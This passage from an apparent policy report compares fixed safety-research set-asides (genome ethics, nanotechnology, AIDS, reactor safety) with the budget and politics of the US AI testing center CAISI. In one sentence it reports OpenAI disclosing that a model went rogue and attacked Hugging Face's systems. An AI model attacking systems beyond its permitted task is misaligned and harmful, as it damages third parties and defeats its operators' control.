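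The advisory group was the part of the program closest to policy, and it had set up task forces on insurance and privacy. In early 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. Andrews resigned, complaining of interference with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had to be limited. He and an Energy Department official then commissioned an outside review, which recommended restructuring the group and moving its policy work elsewhere in the government. The remaining members resigned, and the group no longer existed by 1997.

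Through all this, the law still guaranteed 5 percent for ethics research, but the director of the genome center made most of the decisions about how to use it. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly replaced Andrews, thought the group should be independent of the center. He also asked why the split was 95 to 5 instead of 50 to 50, though an even split would not have settled who was in charge.

A host agency can also shape the research in less obvious ways. An outside panel found in 2000 that the program had funded few studies of the broader social effects of genetics. Dolan and colleagues suspect that NHGRI's aims are part of the reason, since the institute needs patients to join its studies and accept genetic medicine. An AI agency that wants the public to adopt AI could similarly favor research on why people distrust the technology.

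The Energy Department's share had the same origin as NIH's, but the 1993 mandate did not cover it, and the department eventually closed its program. This suggests that the law helped NIH's program last. However, the department's program would have been easier to close in any case because it was much smaller. It had spent $18.2 million by the end of fiscal 1999, compared with more than $58 million at NIH, and had a single staff member at that point.

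Other governments copied the idea. The Dutch government put €189 million into genomics in 2001 and reserved 4 percent for ethical, social and legal research, and Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programs have allocated between 2 and 5 percent.

### Counting nanotechnology safety

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials so small that their properties can change. At that scale, opaque copper becomes transparent, and some particles may pass from the blood into the brain. The US government has coordinated its nanotechnology research through the National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001. No law reserved a fixed share of the funding for safety research, but the debate over whether to reserve one led several people to add up what agencies were already spending on it.

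The official fiscal 2006 figure for research on environmental, health and safety risks was $37.7 million, or 2.8 percent of the initiative's total. It included only projects whose "primary purpose" was to understand and address the technology's risks.

Congress's auditors at GAO checked the projects behind that figure at the five agencies with nearly all the money. Their report, *Nanotechnology* (2008), concluded that 22 of the 119 projects, with about $6.5 million of the $37 million, were not mainly about risks. Many used nanotechnology to solve other environmental or safety problems. NSF had counted research on filtering water and gases and on cleaning up polluted soil, and the federal workplace safety institute had counted work on sensors for toxic gas. Twenty of the 22 projects were NSF's, and they made up 30 percent of its reported safety money.

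The agencies don't seem to have misclassified these projects to deceive anyone. Until fiscal 2005 the initiative had a category for environmental improvement, and many of the projects began there. When officials replaced the categories, the agencies put the leftover projects under safety because nothing else fit better. They had no quota to meet. A set-aside would create one, which would give agencies a reason to misclassify projects deliberately.

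The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, used a stricter test. It graded the 246 projects in the government's 2008 safety research strategy by their relevance to risk, using published abstracts. Only 62 were "highly relevant", and they had cost about $13 million in 2006. The group's *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* compared this with nearly $24 million in Europe. Setting the $13 million against the official $37.7 million is a harsh comparison, because the group counted only projects with its top grade. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard's (2008) testimony to a House committee as the group's chief science adviser, also gave figures for the second grade and for a wider list of projects.

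In 2007, the White House budget office made another count, asking agencies for all their 2006 research related to five categories of safety need. The research they reported totaled $67 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety*.

| Count of fiscal 2006 spending | Amount | Share of all nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|
| Maynard: highly relevant, government's list | $13 million | 1.0% |
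| Maynard: highly relevant, wider list | $20 million | 1.5% |
| Maynard: highly or substantially relevant, government's list | $29 million | 2.1% |
| GAO: mainly about risks, five agencies | $30.5 million | 2.3% |
| Official figure | $37.7 million | 2.8% |
| Agencies' answers to the budget office | $67 million | 5.0% |

So if a 5 percent rule had been in force in 2006, the agencies could have cited a list of projects to show that they had met it exactly, and a critic could have cited another to show that they had spent only a fifth of the required amount.

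A strict test can also leave out useful work. GAO found that the Food and Drug Administration had used operating funds for 15 risk projects, including one on whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. None of them appeared in the official total because the agency had no research budget. NIH's work on delivering drugs with nanoparticles also produced information on whether the particles were toxic, but its main purpose was medical. The president's science advisers went further and argued that safety research often can't be separated from research on a particular use. There is some truth in this, but agencies that receive money for safety could also use the argument to justify spending it on other research.

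The auditors recommended clearer instructions for agencies, and the White House science office agreed to review the matter. Four years later, GAO (2012) again found that 18 percent of the projects reported for 2010 were not clearly aimed at risks, and agencies still had no detailed guidance.

Reported spending on safety still rose quickly, to $91.6 million in 2010, or 5.1 percent of the total. If the share had stayed at 2.8 percent, growth in the overall budget would have brought safety spending to only about $50 million. Most of the increase therefore came from a rising share that no law required. Better or looser counting may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it. A minimum share set in 2006 at the existing level would soon have had no effect.

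Maynard wanted Congress to require at least 10 percent, including at least $50 million a year for specific, urgent questions. In 2008, Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, put a 10 percent minimum, or about $150 million a year, in a draft bill. Even an industry group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, thought 10 percent was a reasonable estimate of what was needed, since uncertainty about risks was scaring customers and investors away. But it wanted a research plan to determine the actual amounts because agencies' needs varied so much.

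The agencies' plans for fiscal 2009 show the difficulty. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), the House Committee on Science and Technology's briefing for the hearing on Gordon's draft, lists $76.4 million for safety out of a planned $1,527 million. A 10 percent rule would have required another $76.3 million. The Defense Department planned to spend $431 million on nanotechnology, including $1.8 million on safety, and the Energy Department planned to spend $311.2 million, including $3 million on safety. If each had raised safety to 10 percent of its nanotechnology spending, the two would have supplied $69.4 million, nearly all of the additional money required.

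But the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety institute, the agencies with the most relevant duties, already planned to spend almost all of their small nanotechnology budgets on risks. The initiative had no money of its own and no power to move any between agencies. A 10 percent rule would have needed either a new way to transfer the money or a large toxicology program at the Pentagon. Maynard saw the problem and asked for a coordinator with the authority and resources to direct funds to the right agencies.

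The president's advisers opposed the minimum on principle because they wanted scientific priorities to guide spending instead of "arbitrary percentages or funding figures". This would have been more persuasive if the government's safety strategy, published that February, had included funding levels or a timetable. Floyd Kvamme, one of the advisers' chairs, argued more persuasively that raising spending too fast does not produce an equal increase in good research, and that safety studies depend on instruments and basic science that also take time to develop. In 2010, a 10 percent rule would have required $178.1 million, nearly twice what agencies reported spending. Raising the minimum by one percentage point a year would have addressed much of this objection, and the genome program had already started at a lower percentage.

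That June the House voted 407 to 6 for a bill to revise the initiative (House Science Committee Democrats, *House Passes Legislation to Strengthen Nanotechnology Safety Research*, 2008), but the 10 percent minimum never took effect.

### AIDS research's tenth

For about 25 years, NIH set aside 10 percent of its budget for AIDS research. The rule began in the early 1990s as an informal agreement with Congress that AIDS funding should grow in step with NIH's whole budget. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS* reports that patients at the time typically survived less than a year. By 2015 the 10 percent share came to $3 billion.

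Congress repeated the 10 percent only in report language and never made it a legal minimum like the genome program's, but NIH followed it and divided the money among its institutes. Each institute had to spend its AIDS allocation every year. Institutes that did not focus mainly on infectious disease handed out about half of the money.

This led to the problems that Kvamme had predicted for nanotechnology, along with more deliberate relabeling. Some institutes stretched the definition of HIV research and others relaxed their quality standards, according to a news item carried by KNUST, a Ghanaian university. An institute focused on another disease might have few strong AIDS proposals in a given year but still have the money, so an official would have had a reason to approve a weak project or to find a connection to HIV in a good project on something else.

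AIDS funding grew with NIH's budget, and this became a problem too. New drugs had given many patients an almost normal life expectancy, and critics asked why the share had not changed. Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *What does a disease deserve?* (2015) summarizes the complaint that AIDS received more money than diseases that did greater harm in the United States, such as heart disease. A fixed percentage could not be adjusted for this because it tied funding to the size of NIH's budget, not to the number of people who were ill.

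The defenders had reasonable answers. Collins, by then the director of NIH, noted in *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* (2015) that about two million people worldwide were still becoming infected every year. Robert Eisinger, the acting head of NIH's AIDS office, pointed to "numerous crossover benefits" for other diseases, including drugs for hepatitis B (Kampala Medical and Public Health Journal, 2015). Treatment Action Group (2015), an AIDS research advocacy organization, wrote to two senators to dispute several of the claims that Senator Bill Cassidy had made against the funding at a hearing that October. Crossover benefits justify the research better than they justify a fixed percentage, because funding almost any large field of medicine would produce some.

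The 10 percent set-aside for AIDS research ended without a vote on the percentage. Congress left the usual 10 percent instruction out of its report for fiscal 2015, and an aide to a Republican critic said the omission was meant as a signal. Collins had already ordered a review of the AIDS research NIH was funding. In August 2015 NIH narrowed the definition of AIDS research by listing the topics that would have priority for the money. VUMC's *NIH Priorities for AIDS Research* sets out these topics, which include vaccines, longer-lasting treatments and reducing new infections. In December NIH dropped the set-aside. KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research* reports that NIH also planned to redirect $65 million in AIDS grants toward ending the epidemic.

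AIDS research kept its funding at first. NIH expected to spend about $3 billion on it again in fiscal 2016, according to KFF's *NIH AIDS Research Budget To Remain About $3B In FY16*. Ending the rule mostly meant that AIDS researchers could no longer count on a tenth of any future increase. The $65 million was only about 2 percent of the total, but there may have been more mislabeled work than that, since NIH may have left some of it alone or moved it gradually.

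### What an AI safety share would need

Researchers have proposed a much larger share for AI safety than any of these. In 2023 a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of the $655.2 million that NSF requested for AI in fiscal 2027 would be about $218 million, more than eight times the request for CAISI. An increase of that size in one year would almost certainly provide more money than the good proposals available could use, as happened at NIH's institutes.

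A recent bill gives Congress a model for writing a percentage into AI law, though not for safety. Representative Valerie Foushee's bill would amend the 2020 AI act so that at least 10 percent of the money for NSF's AI research institutes is reserved for historically Black colleges and groups they lead, according to congress.wiki's *HBCU AI Research Leadership Act* (2026). Reserving money for safety research this way would be harder, because people can read the same grant proposal and disagree about whether it is safety research, while anyone can check whether a college is on the list. Another bill, H.R. 6402, would create grants for research on safer AI, according to congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants*. A grant program would still require a definition of safety, but no one would have to count all other AI spending.

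Counting how much an agency spends on AI and on safety would be a weak point of a fixed percentage. SCSP (2024), a think tank concerned with technology competition, described obstacles to tracking federal research spending by individual program. Suppose an agency reports $400 million of AI research, of which $12 million is for safety, and a new law requires 5 percent. The agency could fund another $8 million of safety research, as Congress intended. It could also reclassify $8 million of existing cybersecurity grants as safety research, or classify only $240 million of its work as AI, so that the original $12 million meets the requirement. Congress could prevent the last of these by applying the percentage to a sum that already appears in budget documents, such as the total for the AI institutes.

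Basing the percentage on one agency's program would also avoid the problem of who pays. A percentage of all federal AI research would create the same problem as in nanotechnology, because the agencies with the largest AI budgets may have the fewest people who can test a model for dangerous behavior.

The definition should separate research on the dangers of AI from research that uses AI against other dangers. A system that detects welfare fraud or finds survivors after an earthquake may be worth paying for, but like the water filter, it doesn't address the technology's own risks. A "primary purpose" test would be stricter than the 2020 act's "trustworthy", but it would still leave hard cases. One reviewer may see research on making a model follow instructions reliably as mainly about safety, while another sees it as mainly about building a better product. Grading projects by relevance, as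 Maynard's group did, handles such cases better than a yes-or-no test. The law could count a highly relevant project in full and a substantially relevant one at half its cost, so that $10 million of the first kind and $20 million of the second would count as $20 million.

Congress would also need to require a public list of every project counted, with its abstract and cost. Maynard told the House committee that any assessment of spending without such data was "worthless", and he had to find it project by project for his own recount. GAO could then check the list. For nanotechnology, its staff used abstracts and grant applications to make their own judgments about the projects, then discussed the doubtful ones with the agencies. The review, which also covered planning and coordination, took about eight months. That is a lot of work for a $20 million program, but reading a random sample of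 the projects would take much less.

An audit with no consequences would probably change little, since GAO found the same rate of doubtful projects in 2010 as in 2006. The law could add whatever the auditors reject to the following year's minimum. If they rejected 18 percent of a $20 million set-aside, the next year's minimum would rise to $23.6 million, and the agency would have less reason to count doubtful projects. The agency should also have more than one year to spend the money, so that it doesn't fund bad proposals in September because it has too few good ones.

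## The argument for a separate budget line and the record of the federal AI testing center

If a law reserves a fixed percentage of an agency's AI spending for safety research, someone has to add up all of that spending and decide which projects count as safety research. Congress can avoid that work by naming a dollar amount for one program.

The first argument for a separate budget line is that it makes it harder for managers to move money to other uses. If NIST's leaders plan internally to spend $10 million on model testing, they can give $4 million of it to another laboratory in March without telling anyone. If Congress has specified the $10 million, they have to ask permission, or at least explain the change to the committee that funds them. A separate line also tends to carry over from year to year. Budget officials usually start with last year's figure and argue about the change, so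 a program with a $10 million line has to justify only an increase, while a program without one has to justify every dollar. A published figure also lets outsiders compare what an agency promised with what it did, and gives advocates one number to defend when a legislator has little time for the subject.

But a visible sum is also easier to cut. An official who needs to save $10 million can strike out a $10 million line without deciding which laboratory should lose money. The sum can also become a limit, because an agency that might have spent $20 million from a lump sum will hesitate to exceed a figure that Congress chose. Naming a sum doesn't raise the bill's total either, so the program still competes for money with the FBI and the federal prisons. According to Congressional Research Service figures, the administration's 2027 request would raise the Justice Department's funding by 13.0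 percent and cut funding for the science agencies in the bill by 31.3 percent.

CAISI is the obvious program for testing these claims, although its separate budget line is weak. The amount appears in the instructions that accompany the law, but the law itself does not mention the center.

### Three years at $10 million

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. The figures for NIST's AI work as a whole come from its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

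| Fiscal year | CAISI | All of NIST's AI work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | No comparable figure | Enacted |
| 2025 | $10 million | $51 million | 2024 levels extended |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million (NIST counts $11 million) | At least $55 million (NIST counts $56 million) | Enacted |
| 2027 request | $27 million | $73 million | Sent to Congress in April 2026 |
| 2027 House bill | No sum in the text | No sum in the text | Approved by committee |

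The record mostly supports the claim about starting points. The $10 million survived a year in which Congress never finished its spending bills, a change of president and the renaming of the center. The 2027 request also builds on it, since NIST asks for $16 million on top of what it calls the center's existing base.

The initial $10 million figure for CAISI stayed the same from 2024 through 2026. At 3 percent annual inflation, that amount buys about 6 percent less in 2026 than it did in 2024. Over the same period, AI companies released far more capable models for CAISI to test. NIST's budget for all AI work rose by $5 million between 2025 and 2026, but by the agency's own count only about $1 million of that reached CAISI.

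The $11 million figure has been useful to people who want more money for the center. Reporters and lawmakers of both parties quote it, and it is easy to compare with the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte thinks the center needs. It is less useful for checking what NIST does, because it appears only in a paragraph of explanation in the budget submission. The tables there have a row for AI but none for CAISI, so an outsider can see whether NIST cut its AI work, but not whether it moved money from the testing center to another AI project.

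The AI row shows that NIST was slow to spend. It had $51.0 million for AI in 2025 and committed only $38.2 million. For 2026 it planned to commit $70.0 million, which is $14.0 million more than that year's new money. The leftover funds therefore seem to have stayed with AI, as supporters of named sums would hope, but a quarter of the 2025 money went unused for a year. Unfilled jobs are probably part of the reason, since the AI program had 81 positions but only the equivalent of 67 full-time workers. Someone looking for savings would also notice an unspent balance in a published table.

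### A floor for AI and a ceiling for CAISI

For fiscal 2026, Congress set a minimum for NIST's spending on AI but only a maximum for the portion meant to expand that work through CAISI. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for the CAISI expansion.

NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI, of which no more than $10 million may go to CAISI, the testing center. The wording sets no minimum for CAISI, so NIST could give it $10 million, $3 million or nothing. Whatever NIST chooses, at least $45 million must go to the rest of its AI program.

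| What NIST might do | CAISI | Other AI work | Within both instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund both as Congress expected | $10 million | $45 million | Yes |
| Stop funding CAISI and spend the money on other AI work | $0 | $55 million | Yes |
| Cut all AI work by a tenth | $9 million | $40.5 million | No, below the floor |
| Double CAISI's budget | $20 million | $45 million | No, above the ceiling |

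Other rules in the same law make the second row less likely. As MeriTalk describes them, agencies may not reprogram funds to eliminate a program, or to cut its money or staff by more than 5 percent, unless Congress approves. For a $10 million program, 5 percent is $500,000. But the phrase "up to" sets no baseline for measuring a cut. The baseline would probably come from the spending plan that each agency had to send to Congress within 45 days. NIST would then have the most freedom to underfund the center when it wrote that plan, and much less afterward. The October 2026 court ruling on the Agriculture Department, which struck down an exception for committee approval, also leaves some doubt about how such rules work.

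NIST does not appear to have used this freedom against CAISI, since its count of $11 million is slightly above the ceiling. The risk is that a less friendly NIST director could do so.

Congress can write much tighter instructions. In the same 2026 agreement, it gave the Manufacturing Extension Partnership $175 million, barred NIST from reducing the number of active centers, and required at least 85 percent of the money to go directly to them. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House version of the 2027 bill, reserves "not less than" $16.4 million for enforcing trade penalties against China, which is almost exactly the increase NIST has requested for CAISI. A similarly short clause could reserve money for CAISI.

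Appropriators may have preferred a ceiling because it assured NIST's other laboratories that the new center would take no more than $10 million from them. Members who doubted the center could also accept a ceiling, since it did not require NIST to spend the money. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the objection that a separate line can limit a program's funding as well as protect it.

### Borrowed money and donated money

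CAISI has had more to spend than the amount in its budget line. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting the $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help civilian agencies update their technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA) oversees the fund, which has invested more than $1.1 billion in 74 projects. NIST's accounts show a $4.3 million transfer from the GSA for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2025. This may be part of the loan, though the entry doesn't name CAISI.

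Agencies normally have to repay some or all of the money they take from the fund. In February 2024 the fund's managers set a minimum repayment of 50 percent for new investments, and in May 2025 they began to favor full repayment, with possible exceptions for urgent cybersecurity and modernization work. Depending on the terms, NIST could owe between $5 million and $10 million for the center. If NIST had to repay the full $10 million over five years out of CAISI's line, the center would have $8 million a year left, so the loan mostly lets CAISI spend sooner. This debt may be why Representative Lofgren's withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363 covered the "reimbursement of loans", in the words of the House Science Committee's record.

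The loan shows that a program with a low funding ceiling can seek money elsewhere. Another such loan would be hard to get, because the House and Senate bills for 2027 would each add only $5 million to the entire fund.

In 2023 NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant program for AI safety research, and shared the cost with the funder Open Philanthropy. NSF did not have to repay the donor, which is now called Coefficient Giving and is also Transformer's main funder. The partners planned to award about $20 million. Applicants had to propose research on making AI systems safe, so the program had a much clearer purpose than CAISI's budget line, which covers work ranging from biological risks to Chinese competitors. A donor who pays for safety research can also object if the agency spends the money on something else. But donors can stop giving, and the partnership did not give safety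 research a permanent place in NSF's budget.

### Why the 2027 request went up

NIST wants to raise CAISI's budget sharply while cutting almost everything else. Its submission gives the center $27 million, an $11 million base plus an increase of $16.053 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, puts the total at $28.0 million. The presentation seems to have credited CAISI with the full $17.0 million increase proposed for NIST's AI budget. According to the House Science Committee's briefing paper, $0.947 million of that increase is an adjustment to the base for all of NIST's AI work. Starting from Congress's $10 million instead of NIST's $11 million gives about $26 million. The $27 million figure is the best supported of the three.

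The request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, excluding projects that members of Congress requested for particular recipients. At its old share of that total, CAISI would get about $7.9 million. This comparison slightly overstates how well CAISI fares, because much of the cut comes from closing the manufacturing partnership and spending less on buildings. NIST's laboratory budget is a fairer comparison. It would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and CAISI's old share of it would be about $9.5 million. Either way, the request gives the center around three times what it would have received under a proportional cut.

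Having a separate line does not explain this, because NIST proposed to cut other programs with lines of their own.

| NIST program | Fiscal 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, including CAISI | $56.0 million | $73.0 million | +30% |
| Quantum technology | $90.0 million | $62.0 million | −31% |
| Biotechnology | $57.4 million | $38.0 million | −34% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | $88.0 million | $85.0 million | −3% |
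| Fundamental and applied measurement | $253.1 million | $204.5 million | −19% |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | $175.0 million | $0 | −100% |

NIST's tables have rows for quantum technology and biotechnology but not for CAISI. The House bill specifies a sum for the manufacturing partnership, while the request would eliminate the partnership's funding. Visibility doesn't seem to have attracted the cuts, since the largest dollar cut to laboratory work fell on fundamental measurement, one of NIST's most obscure subjects.

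The new name is a more likely explanation, but still a doubtful one. The center dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, and Congress then gave it $10 million for 2026, the same amount it had received as the AI Safety Institute. If the name alone attracted money, it did not do so right away. Presenting a program as a matter of competitiveness was also not enough to protect its funding. NIST describes AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together as part of a battle for global leadership, yet it proposed cutting two of the three by about a third.

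The remaining explanation is the administration's priorities. AI is the only part of NIST for which the request proposes an increase, and NIST ties the money to the president's AI plan and to American "dominance over foreign competitors". The name and the priorities are hard to separate completely, because the administration renamed the center to give it this purpose. A center still called the AI Safety Institute might have faced the same cuts as other NIST programs. But if priorities explain the increase, a later president with different priorities could reverse it just as easily.

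Only part of the increase would go to safety research. About $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models for their capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security, which is close to the core of AI safety research. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations to promote AI that protects "free speech and American values". Some of those evaluations might concern safety and others a model's politics.

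NIST's list of the center's 34 new jobs includes five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking, with either $143,913 or $169,279 budgeted for each of them. Pay and benefits would take about $5.1 million of the increase in the first year, and most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and computing. AI companies can pay such people far more, so Kratsios told the House hearing in July 2026 that he wanted an organization that could attract them for "tours of duty" in government. The day before the hearing, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the center's work was urgent.

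### What Congress has done with the request

The House bill would give NIST's research account $1.0 billion as a lump sum with no expiration date, which would protect it from a pocket rescission. But the bill does not mention CAISI, although it reserves $274.6 million exclusively for local projects and limits spending on official receptions to $5,000.

Without the local projects, NIST's laboratories would get $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested. If NIST still gave AI the requested $73 million, funding for all its other laboratory work would fall from $787.9 million to $652.4 million, or by about 17 percent. The objection about the shared total applies here, because CAISI's increase would be small for Congress but noticeable to NIST's other scientists, who have their own supporters. In the House bill, the committee kept the full $175 million for the manufacturing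 partnership, which the administration wanted to close, but did not name CAISI.

Transformer reports that appropriators capped CAISI's authorization at $20 million, which is the closest thing to a House figure for the center. That would be double the 2026 amount but $7 million less than the request.

The Senate has not settled on a figure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) is marked as a draft for the committee's own use. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents AI research at NIST and two other agencies, along with quantum and weather research, as a way to enhance American competitiveness. As of mid-November, Chair Susan Collins had not announced whether or when the committee would meet to debate its bills, according to The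 Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Until the two chambers agree, the stopgap keeps the center at roughly its 2026 level. Once they agree, advocates should read the wording as closely as the amount, because "up to $27 million" would allow NIST to make the increase, while "no less than $27 million" would direct it to.

An administration's support does not guarantee a separate budget for AI. Congress has so far refused to create the separate $1.2 billion budget for AI and quantum technology that the administration requested for the Energy Department. That request was more than 40 times as large as the administration's request for CAISI. The department can still pay for AI research from its ordinary science accounts, so advocates of a new line for safety research should expect appropriators to ask why existing accounts aren't enough.

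### What the money did not protect

CAISI's budget did not fall in 2026, and the administration asked for more money. That year the center lost two directors, stopped publishing its results and came under closer White House control.

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the center's director after four days. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the center's acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

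In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. In August members of Congress began asking why, and in November the center was still not publishing them.

NIST's budget submission makes the halt easier to judge, because it asked Congress to measure the new money by the number of testing reports the center published. NIST promised eight reports in fiscal 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to twelve and five by 2029. Two months later the administration stopped publication. The claim that a budget line shows what was promised is therefore correct here, and anyone can see that the center is not on course to meet either target. But seeing this did not give Congress a quick way to enforce the promise.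 Lawmakers could cut the center's funding, which would punish the people who wanted to publish.

The center's independence weakened at about the same time. According to the October report relayed by Channel NewsAsia, the three senior officials moving to the White House would answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. If that account is right, Kratsios was already helping to run CAISI when he told Congress in July that it needed more money. His argument about recruitment may be sound, but he stood to gain influence over a larger center.

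A White House official said the move was meant to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions about AI after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some observers told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. Coordination did need fixing. The center seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models days before the administration imposed export controls on them, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision. Critics worry that officials who work for the White House will soften findings that embarrass the AI industry. Outsiders have no good way to tell which side is right without published reports.

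A stronger budget line would not have prevented any of this. Limits on moving money between programs do not stop a president from dismissing a director, and officials can informally start answering to someone else without any change to the budget. A law requiring the center to publish its assessments would address the problem more directly. It might also remove a financial obstacle, because NIST's submission adopts a government-wide policy against paying to publish research results unless a statute requires it or an agency approves in advance. H.R. 9363 would make the center harder to close, but the center could still stop publishing its assessments. The genome project's ethics advisers likewise lost their independence while the law guaranteed their field 5 percent of the project's budget.

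### Britain's institute

The British government's AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISI with far more money. Transformer says it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press says CAISI's budget is about one eighth as large. The two comparisons agree if Transformer counted the loan, which puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, and the Associated Press used $10 million. The British institute therefore probably has between $80 million and $90 million a year. CAISI would have only about a third of that even if Congress granted its whole request.

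The British institute also has more public results. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that CAISI found. Funding is probably one reason, since a larger staff can test more models in more ways. Funding can't be the only reason, because CAISI also tests models and could not publish what it learned after June.

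The British institute has no direct regulatory powers, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so legal power does not explain the difference. Distance from politicians does not explain it either. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and last year the government chose a former official of GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, as interim director. These ties seem to have given the institute influence without silencing it. White House control of CAISI need not have led to secrecy either, and it matters more whether the people in charge want the results made public.

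Britain does not secure its institute's money in the way American advocates of a separate line want. The institute sits inside the government's science and technology department. Ministers set departments' budgets in spending reviews that usually cover several years, and Parliament then approves each department's spending in broad totals. A small institute in this system depends mainly on its minister and the Treasury, much as CAISI depends on NIST. But a multi-year plan lets it hire people without wondering what will happen on December 11, and, as in Canada, a majority government can normally pass the budget it announces. Still, a new government could shrink the institute without repealing anything, and its researchers would have no better claim to the money than the staff of the Indian Health Service's program had in *Lincoln v. Vigil*.

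## What happened when other safety and health research got separate funding

CAISI has had funding designated for it by name for only three years, which is too short to show how such an arrangement works over the long term. Research on reactor safety, gun violence and the brain has a longer record. Congress gave each of these fields separate funding of some kind, with mixed results.

### Reactor safety and the breeder

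The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power in the United States and licensed reactors. Critics called this a conflict of interest, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over licensing. The AEC placed safety research on the promotional side, in the division that developed new reactors. Milton Shaw, whom Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes as a forceful and skillful manager with little interest in tact, led that division from the mid-1960s.

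Shaw wanted the government to concentrate on the breeder, a reactor that makes new fuel from uranium that ordinary water-cooled reactors leave unused. Those reactors burned only about 1 percent of their uranium. American utilities ordered a hundred nuclear plants between 1965 and 1970, all water-cooled. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Shaw and others felt that industry could now take over research on that design.

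The White House budget office had similar doubts. In a meeting record published by the NRC, one participant told the AEC's safety advisers that budget officials questioned why the government should fund safety research for water reactors when the industry was already large. Someone could make the same objection about AI, whose developers are far richer than CAISI. But a company has less reason to pay for research that might show its product is dangerous or that would help its competitors just as much.

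According to official figures, the government spent $682 million on the main breeder program from 1969 through 1972, and the program's share of federal energy research rose from 37 to 45 percent. Cochran cites an estimate that the real shift was larger because the AEC had diverted many of its general safety programs to problems specific to the breeder. Managers could do this by keeping a project's "safety" label while changing which reactor the project studied.

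Meanwhile, the water reactors had an unsolved safety problem. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to supply more. In small-scale tests in Idaho around the end of 1970, most of the emergency water ran out through the break before it could cool the simulated core. Nobody knew whether a full-size reactor would behave the same way, and the AEC had not finished the larger test reactor that could help answer the question.

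The AEC issued temporary rules for emergency cooling, which critics challenged in a public hearing that lasted about two years. The AEC announced final requirements in December 1973. By then its chair, Dixy Lee Ray, had moved safety research out of Shaw's division into a separate one, and Shaw had left. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, an opinion piece in Physics Today by a former Los Alamos reactor employee, argues that Shaw's focus on the breeder had lasting consequences for safety.

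Congress then separated the two jobs completely. Its *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) declared it in the public interest to separate licensing from the AEC's other functions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and another agency took over reactor development. The act also gave the NRC a research office. According to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 5845 (Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research)*, the office is legally responsible for doing or paying for the research that the commission thinks it needs for regulation, so the people who used the results could now choose the questions.

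The larger test reactor finally ran its first nuclear test in 1978. Its results helped show that the emergency cooling rules were more cautious than necessary, and the NRC loosened them in 1988, so better safety research doesn't always lead to stricter rules. The new office also made mistakes. It had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with a much smaller leak through a stuck valve.

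The office's budget grew in its early years and then fell for most of the 1980s and 1990s, to well under half of its peak. Some decline made sense because utilities had stopped ordering reactors and the most expensive tests were over. Industry fees may have added to the pressure. Since 1990 the law has required the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, which have a reason to question research they don't want. CAISI could have faced similar objections under the Great American AI Act, which would have let it charge fees to AI developers.

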